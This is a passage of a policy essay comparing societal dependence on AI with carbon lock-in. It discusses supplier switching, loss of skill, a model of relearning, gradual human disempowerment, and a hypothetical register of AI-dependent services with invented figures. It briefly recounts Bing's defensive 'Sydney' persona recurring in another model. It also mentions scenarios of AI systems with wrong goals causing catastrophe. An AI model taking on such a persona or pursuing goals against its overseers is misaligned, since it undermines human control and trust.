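Even a useful dependence can leave too little protection against failure, however. Suppose the insurer could keep a team of assessors in practice for $1 million a year. Each year there is a 2% chance of a long withdrawal of AI, which would cost the insurer $30 million if it had no team. The team would save the insurer an average of $600,000 a year, so the insurer is right to do without it. But if the same withdrawal would also cost policyholders $40 million, the team is worth $1.4 million a year to the insurer and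 policyholders combined, and the insurer still has no reason to pay for it. This is the same problem as unpriced CO2, and a regulator could correct it by requiring a fallback or making the insurer liable for the policyholders' losses.

### Changing supplier is not doing without AI

Firms are adapting to AI in several of the ways that Unruh described for the car. Schön and colleagues report that industry standards, courses and research priorities are forming around large models that need specialised hardware. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes companies that would have to overhaul several connected layers of technology to leave a supplier, and suppliers whose non-negotiable terms disclaim responsibility. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on an older finding in economics that when switching costs are high, sellers first invest in winning customers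 and then raise prices. Switching costs also make oversight less effective, since a customer who discovers a fault may be unable to change suppliers.

The usual objection is that AI suppliers are easy to replace. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) contrasts them with sellers of business software such as SAP and Oracle, whose customers have built years of procedures around one product. A company that writes its own software with AI keeps the code and can choose among several AI suppliers with similar abilities. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) adds that many companies now put routing software between their products and the models, which may make switching even easier. Lock-in remains where a company has built a product around one model's features or retrained that model on its own data. The June withdrawal is consistent with the objection, since at least one company moved its customers'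 agents to another model the same day.

One set of market data seems to show switching costs in AI, but it is weak evidence because it comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily send requests to many different models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study which found that closed models handled about 80% of the text processed there between May and September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of words), compared with $0.23 for open models that achieved about 90% of their performance. The study estimated that moving work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year. Customers may have stayed with closed models because they thought the extra performance was worth the money.

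All of this concerns the choice between suppliers. Shared octane ratings made petrol cars more convenient by letting drivers fill up at any station, but they didn't make it easier to give up petrol. Competition between AI suppliers could have the same effect. A hospital that can choose among five models is better protected against losing any one of them, so it has less reason to keep staff who can work without any AI model. The objection is therefore a good answer to fears about a supplier's market power, but it doesn't address dependence on AI in general.

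AI might also make it easier to leave a technology. It can translate old programs, document them and connect them to a replacement, which should loosen some of the oldest kinds of software lock-in. Schieferdecker replies that AI agents can shift an organisation's dependence from a software platform or infrastructure provider to the AI models and tools with which it produces its software. Both points seem right. An organisation that plans to leave AI could first use it to write manuals and train people, which may make a planned exit easier, but it would not have that help if AI were withdrawn suddenly.

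### Growth before the harm is clear

This premise is less true of carbon than it appears. Ignorance of global warming helps explain how the fossil-fuel system began, but not why people kept building it long after the risk was well known.

For AI, the evidence of harm is still early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds some signs that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. It finds no effect on total employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. If a profession stops hiring beginners, its experienced members can still do the work without AI, so the fallback looks sound until they retire. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they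 think AI will take over, even before it does. The fallback could then shrink before AI is able to do the work.

However, many AI failures are visible at once. A wrong answer or an outage harms somebody the same day, whereas the warming from a tonne of CO2 is spread over the whole world and lasts for centuries. A missing fallback is harder to notice, because nobody needs it while the AI works. But an organisation can easily check for one by switching the AI off for a day and seeing what its staff can do. The premise probably holds for most services now, though regular drills would do much to make it false.

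### Short-lived models and lasting dependence

Companies replace chips and models much sooner than coal plants. Robbins and van Wynsberghe themselves point out that when people's behaviour changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, many AI systems failed and needed new models. If we count the commitment only up to the next major reinvestment, as we can for a blast furnace that needs relining, most AI-dependent services commit their users for only a few years. Each replacement is also a chance to reconsider, which power plant owners rarely get.

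Behaviour can still pass from one model to the next through training data. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional, defensive persona that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their texts became training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, falls into similar behaviour after only a few lines of prompting. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls such traces "foundational imprints" and expects early choices about training data and safety rules to leave them too. But Sydney is weak evidence that early choices are hard to undo, because it did little damage and developers now usually adjust their models to suppress it.

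Lambiotte's model gives a better reason to doubt that short-lived equipment prevents lock-in. Each person in it works either unaided or with AI. The value of unaided work equals the person's skill, which runs from 0 to 1, while AI-assisted work has the same value, b, whoever does it. Skill rises with practice and falls with reliance on AI. People occasionally compare themselves with a random colleague and are more likely to copy one whose work is worth more.

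A population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1, so that AI beats expert work. Once everyone has lost their skill, b has to fall much further before they return, because anybody who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and may go back to AI before regaining it. When selection is weak, meaning that people pay little attention to differences in results, this lower threshold is

return threshold = ρ ÷ (1 + ρ), where ρ = 2 × rate of relearning ÷ rate at which people reconsider

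With ρ at 0.4, the formula gives a threshold of 0.29. With the stronger selection that Lambiotte mostly uses, the threshold is 0.32, and it rises to 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. When b is between the threshold and 1, a population can settle into using AI or doing without it, depending on its history. A period of low prices that lifts b above 1 for long enough can therefore leave people relying on AI after prices return to normal, even if no long-lived equipment is involved.

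The rate of forgetting does not appear in the formula. If people forget faster, fewer adopters are enough to tip a divided population towards AI, but once everyone relies on it, whether they go back to working without it depends on how fast they relearn. The colonoscopy study and most others like it measured only the loss of skill.

The model contains no data, and people in it decide one at a time. Suppose somebody could make them all stop together. With b at 0.6 and a relearning rate of 0.2 a year, which corresponds to the 0.32 threshold if people reconsider once a year on average, the equation for skill gives

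time until unaided work matches AI = −ln(1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 4.6 years

After that, few would gain by going back. The dependence can then still be reversed if somebody has the authority to impose the several bad years that reversal would take.

### Who could order an exit

Governments now have some of that authority, as the American order of June 2026 showed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it may not last. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and judges. Soldiers might refuse an order, and officials and judges have some discretion in how they apply the law. If AI does this work, the government needs its citizens less and has less reason to listen to them.

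Their main historical example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tends to be less accountable to its people. They expect a similar loss of accountability in the economy and in culture, with losses in one area making the others worse. Companies that profit from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as each firm or ministry keeps choosing the cheaper or faster option. The result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, because the same process would weaken the means by which societies normally correct their mistakes.

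Fossil-fuel companies have delayed that kind of correction by lobbying ministers, suing governments and defending subsidies, but the people who draft a closure law, as in Germany, can do so without relying on a coal company's analysis. A ministry that used AI to weigh evidence, write rules and inspect companies might need AI to plan how to stop using it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end point at which people keep their votes and formal powers but lack the expertise to contest AI systems' decisions.

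The contrast has limits. Oil revenue has changed how some states treat their citizens, and regulators who order coal plants to close also depend on electricity. Some of what is happening with AI is ordinary industry influence. According to *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, regulators who rely on harmonised technical standards leave part of their judgement to standards bodies that AI suppliers influence.

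Critics doubt that the process would go as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, one critic argues that wages might vanish, but people would still own the companies and receive the income, and they could tax whatever AI systems earned. If AI systems do what their users want, the critic thinks a few people are likely to gain extreme power. The critic guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either this or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals. The notes also suggest that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be an improvement, because people often decide badly, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

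The point about ownership is strong, but it only partly defends the premise. A few dozen executives and officials could still order an exit, while most of the people who might want one could not. Those few would also tend to gain from carrying on. The carbon record is a reason not to rely on a later response, since governments have known about the risk for decades without achieving a lasting fall in emissions. But change can be quick once it starts, as it was in Britain's exit from coal.

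Jedlička criticises the scenario for containing only feedback that makes matters worse, when real societies also resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may organise better than the weavers did. Countries also regulate AI differently, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a bloc to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues also think that countries that hold back may lose ground to those that do not.

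Neither side has measured anything that would settle this. Kulveit and colleagues accept that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a society serves its people. They propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its share of major corporate decisions, and the complexity of legislation. These measures could show whether reliance is growing, but not whether an order to stop would work.

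### A register of AI-dependent services

Commitment accounting would need more concrete data, such as a register of AI-dependent services similar to the power-plant database that Davis and Socolow used. The register could list each service's start date, its expected life, how intensively it uses AI, and how long its operator would need to restore a fallback.

Deciding which services to include is already difficult. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, offers a usable test. Something becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, people need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. Many uses of AI, including most film recommendations, would fail this test.

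Each entry would also be less certain than one for a power plant. Organizations often add AI through a series of software updates, so its start date is less clear than a plant's first day of operation. Too few AI-dependent services have closed to show how long they usually last. The time to restore a fallback is hard to know without a drill, and it changes as staff leave or lose practice.

The following example is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented. It lists three services at the start of 2027.

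| Service | Start | Expected life | Work done with AI each year | Time to restore a fallback | Longest tolerable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital reading scans | January 2025 | 10 years | 40,000 scans | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Bank screening payments | January 2024 | 6 years | 200 million payments | 1 month | 1 day |
| City deciding benefit claims | January 2026 | 15 years | 60,000 claims | 24 months | 1 month |

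Multiplying each service's yearly work by its remaining years, as for a power plant's emissions, gives 320,000 scans, 600 million payments and 840,000 claims. These add up to about 601 million tasks, but the total is useless because the bank accounts for 99.8% of it, even though the bank's fallback is the quickest to restore. The total also doesn't measure harm, since a scan that AI reads well is a benefit, while every tonne of CO2 adds to warming.

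The amount of work that would pile up during a failure is a closer measure of harm. Suppose all three services lost their AI on the same day and did nothing until their fallbacks were ready. A doctor needs 15 minutes for a scan, and an official needs two hours for a claim. Bank staff check one payment in a thousand and spend six minutes on each one they check.

| Service | Backlog | Staff time to clear it |
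|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 40,000 scans | 10,000 hours |
| Bank | 17 million payments | about 1,700 hours |
| City | 120,000 claims | 240,000 hours |

Now the city accounts for 95% of the total and the bank for less than 1%. But an hour's delay in finding a cancer is not equivalent to an hour's delay in paying a benefit, and a day without payment checks could do more harm than either. To add these harms up in money, analysts would first have to put a price on each kind. Carbon analysts can add up the tonnes first and argue about the price of the damage afterwards, because a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on warming whichever plant emits it.

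*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against such totals in general. Rescaling two unrelated measures to run from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable, and a combined score can hide a serious weakness in one place behind improvements elsewhere. The paper recommends separate requirements for different kinds of failure.

A register could apply that advice by listing each service's restoration time next to the longest interruption its users could tolerate. Both are lengths of time, so nobody has to decide how many payments or benefit claims a scan is worth. In the example, all three services, including the bank, would take longer to restore than their users could tolerate. A regulator could then require the hospital to keep enough doctors in practice to restore its service within two weeks.

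The register would also need to record which supplier and model each service uses, because if the hospital and the city relied on the same one, its withdrawal could stop both services. Even a complete register would give only a count, for each sector, of services without an adequate fallback. Nobody has worked out how many such services a country can safely have, so the count could not be compared with a limit the way committed emissions can be compared with a carbon budget.
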